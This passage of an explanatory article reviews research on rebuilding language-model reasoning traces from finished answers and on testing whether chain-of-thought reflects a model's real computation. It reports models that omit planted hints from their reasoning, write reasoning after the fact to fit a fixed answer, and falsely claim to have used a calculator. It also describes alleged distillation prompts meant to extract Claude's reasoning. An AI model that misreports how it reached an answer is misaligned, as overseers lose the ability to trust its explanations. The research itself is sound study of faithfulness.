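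Suppose the model also proposes "I'll write that the lamp stayed dark." The probabilities might rise to 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, for a perplexity of 1.14. This version would easily get the best score, although it states the answer without any planning. A good score can therefore come from either an idea that leads to the story or a leaked piece of the story.

Wang and colleagues try to prevent this in their prompts. The prompt for the draft includes a promise in capital letters not to copy the solution. For long texts, they also ask for an outline of each paragraph's key content at the end of the trace. In the prompt for alternatives, they write that a draft of the text should be "neither too vague nor a direct copy". Some overlap with the answer is therefore part of the design. This is reasonable for writing, since writers make outlines, but it also means the search can easily lower the perplexity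 by making the outline more specific.

Other instructions make the trace look as if it was written before the answer. The model must think aloud in the first person, use phrases such as "hmm" and "wait", and avoid the past tense. It must also make the reader feel that the finished piece is "the inevitable product of your thinking".

Wang and colleagues report that the search lowered perplexity for the vast majority of examples and tended to lengthen the traces. They interpret the extra length as more detailed reasoning, but it could also reflect more detail about the answer, which would lower perplexity too.

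### The 20,000 traces

The resulting dataset, DeepWriting-20K, contains about 20,000 traces for 16,000 different requests. Its texts are forum stories, Project Gutenberg classics and material from existing collections, one of which consists of conversations with ChatGPT. The forum stories come with the prompts they were written for, and Wang and colleagues used readers' upvotes as a sign of quality. The classics have no prompts, so they used GPT-4o to generate a request that each might answer, based on its opening paragraphs, which means that both the request and the reasoning are reconstructed for these texts.

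Wang and colleagues report that literature and the arts make up 48% of the dataset, followed by finance and business at 14% and science and engineering at 12.2%.

Models fine-tuned on such traces sometimes fell into repetitive loops, so Wang and colleagues added two filters. One removes traces that are still full of phrases like "wait" and "let me think" in their last 10%, because a model trained on them could learn never to stop deliberating. The other removes traces in which the three most frequent word sequences occur too often. Neither filter measures how much of the answer a trace gives away.

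Wang and colleagues then mixed the traces with public ones, mostly for mathematics, code and science, to make a training set of 37,000 examples. They used it to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and named the result DeepWriter-8B. In preliminary experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Base had difficulty learning this way of reasoning.

### How well DeepWriter writes

Wang and colleagues tested DeepWriter on three benchmarks. In LongBench-Write, the model has to write long texts, some of more than 10,000 words. Part A of HelloBench contains open-ended questions, and part B contains creative tasks such as continuing a story. WritingBench covers six fields, from academic writing to advertising, and the table gives the average over all six.

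| Model | LongBench-Write | HelloBench A | HelloBench B | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-8B | 76.5 | 80.1 | 82.6 | 53.0 |
| DeepWriter-8B | 91.3 | 82.6 | 87.5 | 71.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 89.3 | 82.9 | 88.3 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.1 | 83.7 | 87.6 | 75.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 97.8 | 83.9 | 93.2 | 78.7 |

These are strong results for a model that can run on a single graphics card, even though its closed competitors are now well out of date. DeepWriter also scores 19 points higher on WritingBench than LongWriter-8B, an open model built for long texts, but some of that gap probably comes from DeepWriter's better base model, Qwen3, which is newer than the Llama 3.1 model LongWriter is based on.

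Language models did all the judging. Claude 3.7 scored LongBench-Write and WritingBench, and GPT-4o scored HelloBench, so each model also scored its own outputs. A preference for their own outputs doesn't fully explain the ranking, since Claude 3.7 also came first when GPT-4o was the judge. But models may share preferences that human readers don't have. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method could be biased, and they don't report ratings by human readers.

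They also had a model rate outputs on five qualities related to "deep thinking", including logical consistency and depth of analysis. DeepWriter far outscored LongWriter, which they take as confirmation that their method improves the underlying reasoning and not just the fluency of the text. But a judge that reads the output can only assess whether the text seems well thought out, which doesn't establish that the underlying reasoning improved.

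### How much comes from the traces

To find out which parts of the method matter, Wang and colleagues retrained the model with one part missing at a time. Two of these experiments bear directly on the rebuilt traces:

| Training data | LongBench-Write | HelloBench A | HelloBench B | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.28 | 82.64 | 87.48 | 71.8 |
| First drafts of the traces, no search | 83.20 | 81.08 | 84.48 | 68.0 |
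| No REER data, public traces only | 82.93 | 70.92 | 73.73 | 62.7 |

On HelloBench B, the score falls from 87.48 to 73.73 without the REER data, but only to 84.48 with unrefined drafts. So on creative tasks, just prompting a model to explain a finished text brings more than three quarters of the gain, and the search adds the other 3 points. But on LongBench-Write, nearly all of the gain depends on the search. This may be because a more detailed outline especially helps keep a very long text on course, though the experiment doesn't test this.

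The 14-point difference in the bottom row reflects the combined value of the texts and the traces. For that experiment, Wang and colleagues trained only on the public data, which is mostly mathematics, code and science. This removed the stories and essays along with the traces, and more than half of the training examples, so the student lost examples of good writing as well as examples of planning. A better test of the traces would be to train on the same stories and essays without any reasoning, but their experiments don't include one.

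The comparison between drafts and refined traces is cleaner because the questions and answers stay the same, but the differences are not large compared with those from other changes to the data. For example, using fewer of the shorter traces lowered the HelloBench B score to 82.19, below the score without any search. Wang and colleagues report one score per configuration and no margins of error, so it is hard to know how much a 3-point difference means.

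### Consistent and predictive, but of what?

Nanbeige's reconstruction model is meant to produce traces that are consistent with the answer, while REER selects traces that make the answer predictable. A trace can have either property without correctly deriving the answer. For the triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, "The perimeter must be longer than 17 cm" is consistent with the answer of 30 cm but doesn't determine it. "I have a feeling it's 30" makes the answer very predictable but doesn't derive it. The trace that mistakenly calculates the area does well on both measures because it also ends in 30.

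Neither property is evidence that the reasoning matches how the original writer, human or model, reached the answer, since both pipelines work only from the question and the finished text. The candidates, criticism and revisions behind Nanbeige's answers contain information about how those answers were produced, but the chain-completion model doesn't receive any of it.

The traces also do not faithfully show how the reconstruction model worked, because they leave out that it had the answer. Neither team measures how heavily its traces depend on the answer. Peng and colleagues later measured this dependence with their anchoring scores.

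REER comes close to meeting one of the conditions for faithfulness that Barez and colleagues list, that the steps must matter. Replacing a segment and recomputing the perplexity tests whether that segment causally affects the scoring model's predictions of the text that follows. But the scoring model is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which didn't write the original story and isn't the model that users will talk to. To learn whether DeepWriter's stories depend on its plans, someone would have to alter a plan that DeepWriter wrote for a new request and see whether the story changes accordingly. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test only on the scoring model, and only to choose their training data.

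## How close does a rebuilt trace come to the original?

The main test uses DeepSeek-R1 because its original traces are visible. Zhang and colleagues had another model rebuild R1's reasoning from its answers, then compared the rebuilt traces with the originals.

Fidelity here means how closely the rebuilt trace resembles the original. It is narrower than faithfulness, which is how accurately a trace describes the computation that produced the answer. A word-for-word copy of R1's trace would have perfect fidelity, but it would describe R1's computation only as well as R1's own trace does.

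### Rebuilding R1's traces

The test uses two separate sets of 10,000 questions from OpenThoughts-114K, which covers mathematics, science, programming and logic. For the first set, Zhang and colleagues fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write the trace from the question and answer, using traces and answers from a model with visible reasoning. For the second set, this reconstruction model receives R1's answers and writes the traces without seeing the ones R1 wrote.

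The training traces come either from R1 or from a weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters, which scores 32.6% on JEEBench, against 87.1% for R1. The weaker model is the more realistic source because outsiders can't train on a closed model's hidden traces. In some runs, the reconstruction model also receives a summary of R1's trace, typically about 540 tokens long and in the style of the summaries OpenAI shows its users. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues prompted Qwen to write the traces without training it.

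| Reconstruction model | Summary given? | Average length in tokens | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | Yes | 979 | 35.36 | 17.60 |
| Prompted only | No | 1,040 | 37.58 | 17.97 |
| Trained on the weak model's traces | Yes | 4,972 | 52.76 | 24.84 |
| Trained on the weak model's traces | No | 5,434 | 49.01 | 21.73 |
| Trained on R1's traces | Yes | 5,767 | 64.42 | 29.17 |
| Trained on R1's traces | No | 6,021 | 57.08 | 27.97 |

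R1's own traces average 6,131 tokens. Token F1 combines the share of the rebuilt trace's tokens that also occur in R1's trace with the share of R1's tokens that also occur in the rebuilt one. It is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either share is low. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both traces contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. (For the highest token F1, Zhang and colleagues give 64.42 in their results table but 58.00 in their discussion.)

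Training made a large difference, even when the training traces came from the weak model. But short traces can't score well on these measures. A 979-token trace can reach a token F1 of at most about 28% against a 6,131-token original, even if every one of its tokens has a match. The averages for prompting are somewhat higher, presumably because R1 wrote much less on some questions. Part of the gain from training therefore came from the model learning to write traces about as long as R1's.

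The summary is the only input that carries information about R1's trace beyond what the answer reveals. Including it raised token F1 by about 4 points for the model trained on weak traces and by about 7 for the model trained on R1's traces. Zhang and colleagues think these figures understate the summary's value, because a summary can also make individual steps more coherent and correct, and word overlap may not reflect that.

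### What two texts with the same words can hide

Overlap scores show that two texts use similar words in similar amounts. They don't show that the texts reason in the same way. Here are two sentences about the triangle from earlier:

> The third side is 13, so the perimeter is 30.

> The perimeter is 30, so the third side is 13.

The first trace derives the perimeter from the side, while the second works backwards from the answer. They contain the same words, so their token F1 is 100%. Their ROUGE-L is only 50% because the words are in a different order, but ROUGE-L would also fall if a trace merely squared 12 before squaring 5. Two traces that follow the same steps in different words can score low on both measures.

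The scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how similar R1's own traces are when it answers the same question twice. If two of those traces had a token F1 of 65%, a rebuilt trace at 64% would be about as close to the original as R1's own second attempt. If they had 85%, the rebuilt trace would be missing much of what is typical of R1. Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

The comparison also lacks a lower baseline. Mathematical traces share many words whatever the problem, including "so", "equals" and R1's frequent "wait". The overlap between R1's traces for unrelated problems would show how much of the 49% to 64% comes from this shared vocabulary. Another useful baseline would be the overlap between the weak model's forward traces and R1's on the same questions. If that overlap also reached 50%, seeing R1's answer would have added little to the resemblance.

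Zhang and colleagues describe the scores of the model trained on R1's traces as an upper bound on achievable fidelity. This holds at most for their own setup, since they themselves suggest that larger reconstruction models and more data could do better.

### Lost mistakes and invented ones

R1's answers in this test usually contain much more than a number. The published examples are worked solutions, some with numbered steps and formulas. A reconstruction model given such an answer already has the main steps of the solution, which makes the task much easier than rebuilding the reasoning behind "30 cm" or a short story. The overlap figures may not hold for short answers or stories.

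A worked solution rarely includes the wrong turns that came before it. In one example, the question is how many different terms remain after expanding

(x + y + z)^2026 + (x − y − z)^2026

A term survives if the exponents of y and z add up to an even number. R1's trace uses a smaller case to rule out the tempting assumption that both exponents have to be even. When the power is 2 instead of 2026, the term yz survives, although both of its exponents are 1. R1 then confirms its count of 1,014², or 1,028,196.

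None of the six numbered points in the summary of this trace mentions the mistake. A reconstruction model working from the summary could still include it, because many people would make the same mistake. But including it would be a guess, because the summary doesn't show whether R1 considered this mistake, a different one or none.

Rebuilt traces can also contain false starts that played no part in finding the answer. In another example, a platoon always has 2 soldiers left over, whether it splits into brigades of 7 or of 12, and the problem asks how many soldiers must join for it to divide evenly both ways. The answer is 82. The trace written by the reconstruction model, which was trained on the weak model's traces, first tries a platoon of 86, calculates 84 − 86 = −2, flags the problem and corrects it. The model was given the answer before it wrote the trace, so the correction is part of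 the style it learned. Later the trace reaches the right number through the false equation 84 + (84 − 2) = 82.

### Students trained on originals and reconstructions

Zhang and colleagues care less about the overlap scores than about whether a student model can learn from the traces. They tested this with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition-level mathematics problems.

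| Training data | MATH500, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| R1's answers | 61.0% | 44.0% | 21.6% | 17.2% |
| R1's answers with summaries | 63.0% | 45.8% | 24.0% | 18.2% |
| The weak model's own traces and answers | 63.2% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 11.3% |
| Rebuilt traces (weak source, no summary) | 66.4% | 44.8% | 29.7% | 16.3% |
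| Rebuilt traces (weak source, summary) | 71.8% | 50.2% | 36.3% | 24.2% |
| Rebuilt traces (R1 source, no summary) | 74.1% | 62.0% | 33.2% | 25.2% |
| Rebuilt traces (R1 source, summary) | 74.4% | 59.2% | 37.1% | 26.1% |
| R1's original traces | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |

The weak model's traces were useful for training a reconstruction model, even though they were poor training material for students. Qwen's score on JEEBench fell to 19.7% when it was trained on them directly. The score rose to 36.3% when the weak traces were used only to train the reconstruction model, and Qwen was trained on the traces that model rebuilt from R1's answers and summaries. The reconstruction model probably learned from the weak traces how to write out reasoning at length, while the correct content came from R1.

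In six of the sixteen comparisons in the table, students trained on rebuilt traces did better than those trained on R1's originals. Five of the six involve the reconstruction model trained on R1's traces. But the largest lead is 2.4 points, and Zhang and colleagues report no margins of error. On a test of 500 problems, the choice of problems alone gives each score an uncertainty of about two points, so it is safer to say that the rebuilt traces were about as good as the originals in these cases. For Qwen on JEEBench, the originals were clearly better, beating the best reconstruction by 6.6 points.

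Coding results were weaker. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Qwen scored between 26.2% and 32.2% after training on rebuilt traces, compared with 28.9% before training and 33.2% after training on the originals. Llama's score fell after training on rebuilt traces, as it did with R1's answers and original traces.

Rebuilt traces that overlapped more with the originals mostly produced better student models, but the relationship is loose. Leaving out the summary lowered the R1-trained model's token F1 from 64.42 to 57.08, yet Llama's score on MATH500 rose from 59.2% to 62.0%. The original traces did not always produce the best student models either, even though their overlap is complete by definition.

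Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, a closed OpenAI model. They had no original traces to compare with, so they could measure only how useful the rebuilt ones were for training. Qwen scored 43.7% on JEEBench after training on rebuilt traces, 27.6% after training on the answers alone, and 1.6% after training on the answers with OpenAI's summaries. The summaries are presumably based on the hidden reasoning, so they are closer to what the model did than a trace invented from them, but training on them helped Qwen far less. However, the 1.6% may be a poor measure of reasoning, because the model trained on summaries also scored 0.0% on the coding test, which suggests that it had stopped giving answers in a usable form.

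### Did rebuilding remove the dead ends?

Some rebuilt traces worked better as training data than the originals. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the originals, where R1 often backtracks or abandons an approach. They say a reconstruction model that is given the final answer writes clean reasoning that leads straight to it.

The idea is plausible, since fine-tuning on a mistaken step also teaches the student to make the same mistake. Nanbeige's decision not to train on the faulty steps in its later agent data reflects the same concern.

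But Zhang and colleagues illustrate the explanation with a side-by-side example and don't measure it, and the lengths don't fit it very well. The traces in five of the six winning cases are 94% or 98% as long as R1's, so if rebuilding removed many dead ends, it must have added nearly as much other text. The reconstruction model in these cases had also learned from R1's traces, including their backtracking, so one would expect it to backtrack too. The platoon trace, which comes from the other reconstruction model, shows that a model can backtrack even when it knows the answer.

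Other explanations are possible. The reconstruction model was fine-tuned from one of the students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so its wording may be easier for that student to learn, though this can't explain the results for Llama. Chance could explain several of the small leads. Someone could test the original explanation by cutting the dead ends out of R1's traces, changing nothing else, and training a student on the result.

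If Zhang and colleagues are right, a trace can teach better because it omits part of the original reasoning. A student model might learn to count the terms of the expanded expression more reliably from a trace that goes straight to the sum of the exponents. That trace would be a less accurate record of R1's reasoning, because it would omit the work R1 did to rule out a mistake and might also omit the doubts R1 expressed. A developer who chooses traces only by how well student models perform after training has no reason to prefer accurate traces, and may end up choosing less accurate ones.

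Original traces sometimes state the answer before deriving it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compares hidden traces of closed models with the summaries that users see, and reports this order in 9 of 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The sample is small, but it suggests that a rebuilt trace that saves the answer for the end could look more like genuine reasoning than the original does.

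### Asking Claude to imagine the reasoning

A developer can also ask a strong model to explain a finished response instead of training a reconstruction model. In its February 2026 statement *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect training data from Claude. Prompts that Anthropic attributes to one of them, DeepSeek, asked Claude to imagine, step by step, the thinking that led to a finished response. Anthropic also alleges that another, Moonshot, later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

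Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It says it identified them with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence, but it doesn't publish that evidence. It says the DeepSeek operation involved more than 150,000 exchanges, but doesn't say how many included requests for imagined reasoning.

The responses from China concern later accusations and distillation in general, and none addresses the prompts about imagined reasoning. In June, after Anthropic made a similar allegation against Alibaba, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alibaba had not replied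 to the newspaper. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers thought related claims by US officials lacked evidence. After further accusations in September, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, reported that Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek had not answered. China's commerce ministry had already rejected similar charges by US agencies as groundless.

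A prompt that gives a model a question and its answer can't retrieve the hidden reasoning that produced the answer. Suppose Claude writes 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and then an answer. Someone pastes the question and answer into a new conversation and asks for the thinking behind the answer. Claude's input now contains the answer but none of the 2,000 tokens. Its weights don't change between conversations, so they don't store the earlier reasoning either. Claude writes a likely continuation of the text it has been given.

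Claude can rebuild a reasoning trace from an answer even if the answer came from another model or a person. If someone pasted in a paragraph by Jane Austen, Claude could write a fluent account of the thinking behind it without any access to Austen's thoughts. When asked for its own reasoning, Claude rebuilds it from the answer in the same way, even if the first person makes the result sound like a memory.

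A rebuilt trace may still resemble the original, because the same model wrote both and tends to approach a problem the same way each time. If it solved a triangle problem with the Pythagorean theorem, it will probably describe using the theorem when asked how it got the answer. But that description is only a good guess, and it will miss any error in the original reasoning that didn't affect the answer, unless the model happens to make the same error again.

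If the hidden reasoning is still part of the input, a model can copy it instead of reconstructing it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes later campaigns that sought this actual hidden reasoning. Anthropic has its models' hidden traces and can ask the same models for imagined ones, so it could measure how close the two come, but neither of its reports includes such a comparison.

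## How well does any written reasoning reflect the computation behind an answer?

Comparing rebuilt traces with the originals doesn't show how faithfully the originals reflect the model's computation. There is no plain-language record of that computation to check them against, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They introduce a known influence on the answer and check whether the trace mentions it, corrupt the trace and see whether the answer changes, measure the model's internal activity, or ask people to judge the text.

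### Does the trace mention a planted hint?

In a hint test, a model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint, say with C. The researcher then asks again with a hint that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. The score is the share of switched answers whose traces do so.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A). This influenced the models' answers, but the models didn't mention it in their explanations.

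Later tests target reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as cited in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions. Five of his six hints were text in the prompt, and these changed the model's answer in 10,276 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace acknowledged relying on the hint.

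| Hint in the prompt | Switched answers | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A metadata tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

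The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the variation.

The hint with the lowest rate most resembles reconstruction, where a model also receives an answer and must give reasons for it. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) uses a hint even closer to reconstruction. The prompt includes a reply written as if the model had said it, "The answer is (A)", then asks the model to explain its reasoning and give a final answer. Of the paper's three hints, this one changed the answers of three small open models most often.

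Most hint tests give the model a wrong answer, while developers mostly give reconstruction models correct ones. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that holds more widely, the usual tests overstate how often models acknowledge being given a correct answer.

The scores also depend heavily on the judging method. The rate for the professor hint was 53.9% with Sonnet as the judge, but 97.3% when Young used keyword rules and a panel of three models for unclear cases. The keyword rules count any mention of the professor, whereas Sonnet had to judge whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. For DeepSeek-R1, Young's 74.8% is nearly twice the earlier 39%. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition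 of acknowledgment. These differences are too large to treat any one figure as the measure of a model's faithfulness.

Which text the judge reads also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its hidden reasoning but not in its visible answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. A reconstruction model that works from the visible answer would therefore often miss an influence that the original model had acknowledged in its hidden reasoning.

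Some switches have nothing to do with the hint. If a model switches at random from its original answer to one of the other three options, it will pick the hinted one a third of the time. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the suggested wrong answer by chance. It also includes only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

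A planted hint can show only whether a model reports that one influence. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses ordinary questions without hints and finds traces that reach an answer through a plainly illogical step without acknowledging it. To test whether the models could recognise such steps, the researchers had them grade their own traces in a new conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 of its human-verified cases. The researchers take this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors, but it is weak evidence because Claude also flagged 40 other traces, out of 69 in total.

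### Does the answer depend on the text?

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested how much a model's answer depends on its trace by cutting the trace short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, then having the model answer. If the answer stays the same without the second half of the trace, the model didn't need that half. If it stays the same despite an inserted mistake, the model wasn't simply following the text. If it changes after a paraphrase, the exact wording mattered. They found that this dependence varied greatly between tasks.

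Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied the truncation test to newer models. They cut off each trace after each sentence in turn and forced the model to answer. In gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, rising about 4.6 times as much there as at the next most important one. After this sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, the answer barely changed. The boundary came 43–68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the benchmark, but only 13–23% of the way through those of Google's gemma-4-26B.

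They then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics by up to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because in the runs with early changes the researchers also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text that might have corrected the error. But the late text clearly mattered less, even though it often contained rechecks and doubts that a reader would take for real deliberation.

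These figures don't describe all reasoning, because Scalena and colleagues kept only traces that improved the model's output. They excluded questions the model could already answer correctly without a trace.

A corruption test can also show where a trace states the answer rather than where the model works it out. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B school mathematics problems with worked solutions that ended in a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia deleted the answer line but kept the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

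Garcia also paired correct reasoning with a wrong answer line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. The rate fell to 30% for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and to about 1% for Qwen2.5-32B. Larger models apparently rely less on the stated answer. The result is still a reason for caution about the commitment boundary, because some of the decisive sentences may just be the first to state the answer, much as a leaked answer gave a REER trace a good perplexity score.

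Changing a single step has the opposite problem. It can make a useful trace look useless, because a model may need its trace as a whole without needing any particular sentence. In the triangle example, deleting "that side is 13 cm" does little harm if "25 + 144 = 169" remains. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that interventions on one step rarely had a meaningful effect, and attributed this to the redundancy of traces. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), corrupting a step of a type that the researchers suspected did not contribute to the answer changed accuracy by just 0.2 points. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) explains that truncation tests whether the beginning of a trace is sufficient, while deleting one step tests whether that step is necessary.

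### Can researchers read the answer before the reasoning?

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on five small models to predict which of two answers the model would give after reasoning. The probes used activations from the last token before the reasoning began.

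The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random "yes" case than to a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
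| Is this sports statement plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe predicted final answers best where reasoning added nothing to accuracy and worst on logic, where reasoning added 24 points. This suggests that the model often has an answer to easy questions before it writes its reasoning but works out logic problems as it writes. In one exception, Qwen 2.5 7B gained almost 12 points from reasoning about anachronisms, although the probe predicted its final answers perfectly.

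Cox and colleagues tested whether the information they had found influences the answer by pushing the activations towards "yes" or "no" while the model wrote. This often flipped the answer, in most cases far more often than an equally strong push in a random direction did. It also changed the traces. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then drew the conclusion that follows. Other traces stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

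This is good evidence that a model can write reasoning to fit an answer. It is weaker evidence that the answer was final before the model wrote anything, because the researchers kept pushing the model throughout the trace. The push may have changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer. The researchers also tested a reasoning model, whose answers were much harder to change.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point in a trace, they compared three predictions of the final answer: a probe's, the answer the model gave if forced to stop, and that of a second model that had read the text so far. On MMLU, which mainly requires recall, the probe and the forced answer were usually right from the start, long before the second model could predict the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level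 science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. For R1, the difference between the probe's and the second model's rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's traces lagged behind its internal state even on hard questions.

In one MMLU example, R1 had to choose the meaning of "New World Order". The probe's confidence was above 90% from the first step, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the options three times. In another example, about Python code, R1 first favoured an answer that was right for Python 2. The probe's prediction changed at about the point where R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3.

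Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations were about twice as common per step in R1's MMLU traces when the probe was not highly confident throughout the trace. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when these expressions of doubt appeared and when the probe's prediction shifted. Frequent use of "wait" in a forward trace is therefore modest evidence that the model was unsure. In a REER trace, it isn't evidence of uncertainty, because the prompt tells the model to use the word.

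Probes can also track an influence that the trace never mentions. On MMLU questions with an expert's hint, Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes recovered the hinted option from Qwen3-8B's activations with 99% accuracy at the start of the trace. Accuracy fell to near chance in the middle and rose to 95% towards the end, possibly because the model used the hint again when producing its answer. They also compared probes with GPT-5 nano, which read the whole trace and judged whether the hint had changed the answer. Probes at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5 nano, and probes run before any reasoning did about as well as it did. GPT-5 nano is a small model, so a stronger one might close some of the gap.

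### Following one computation

A probe can show that activations contain an answer, but not how the model got it. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to map which internal features influence which others as a model processes one prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that worked backwards from a suggested answer of 4 in the trigonometry example.

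They compared this case with two others. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, the map showed it computing the square root of 64, in line with its written reasoning. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423 without a suggested answer, it wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have. The map showed no sign of a real calculation, though the researchers couldn't rule out one that their method missed.

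To check their map of the case where the model worked backwards, the researchers suppressed the features for the suggested 4 and for division by 5. The model then moved away from 0.8, the intermediate value it had chosen to reach 4. When they varied the suggested answer, the written steps in the cosine problem changed to lead to each new suggestion, while the model always reached the correct value in the square root problem.

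This is the most direct evidence that a model can derive its reasoning from an answer, which is what reconstruction requires. But it comes from a few artificial prompts, and the researchers already had a clear idea of what they would find. The map also doesn't show why the model paid attention to the suggestion.

### What can a careful reader detect?

Most users can see only the text of a model's reasoning, so for *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The questions covered logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions.

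The experts attributed 41.66% of the unfaithful traces to post-hoc reasoning, where the steps justify an answer already fixed. They classed another 57.71% as spurious chains, whose steps look coherent but don't really connect the question to the answer. The most common signs were skipped steps (24.36%) and selective explanation (19.74%).

The experts judged 185 of the 790 traces with correct answers (23%) to be unfaithful, compared with 204 of the 393 traces with wrong answers (52%). In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) analysed a released version of the data with somewhat different counts, in which 69% of the unfaithful traces had wrong answers.

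The labels measure some mix of faithfulness, validity and plausibility, because the experts could not observe the models' computation and had to look for signs of unfaithfulness in the text. A smooth derivation written to fit a known answer might well pass as faithful, and a spurious chain could be an accurate record of bad reasoning. The experts agreed with each other very well, but only after discussing disputed cases and discarding those they couldn't resolve, and their agreement doesn't show that they were right about what produced the text.

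Angdembay and colleagues used the labels to evaluate automatic tests. One common test removes each step in turn and measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes. A larger change is meant to show that the answer depends on the steps, so the trace is scored as more faithful. The test tended to score unfaithful traces higher than faithful ones, with an AUC of 0.349. Among traces with correct answers, the average score was 0.405 for those labelled post-hoc and 0.230 for those labelled faithful.

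They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can still reach the answer when a step is missing, whereas a rationalisation is tied closely to its answer. If so, a trace built to lead to a known answer can look more important to that answer than genuine working does. Methods like REER, which select traces for how strongly they predict the answer, would favour such traces.

GPT-4o-mini, which read the traces without being shown the correct answers, matched the human labels better, with an AUC of 0.782. Its AUC was 0.830 on traces with correct answers but only 0.679 on those with wrong answers. However, GPT-4o-mini and the experts both judged text, so their agreement may partly reflect similar ideas of what good reasoning looks like.

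### A trace can use a hint without naming it

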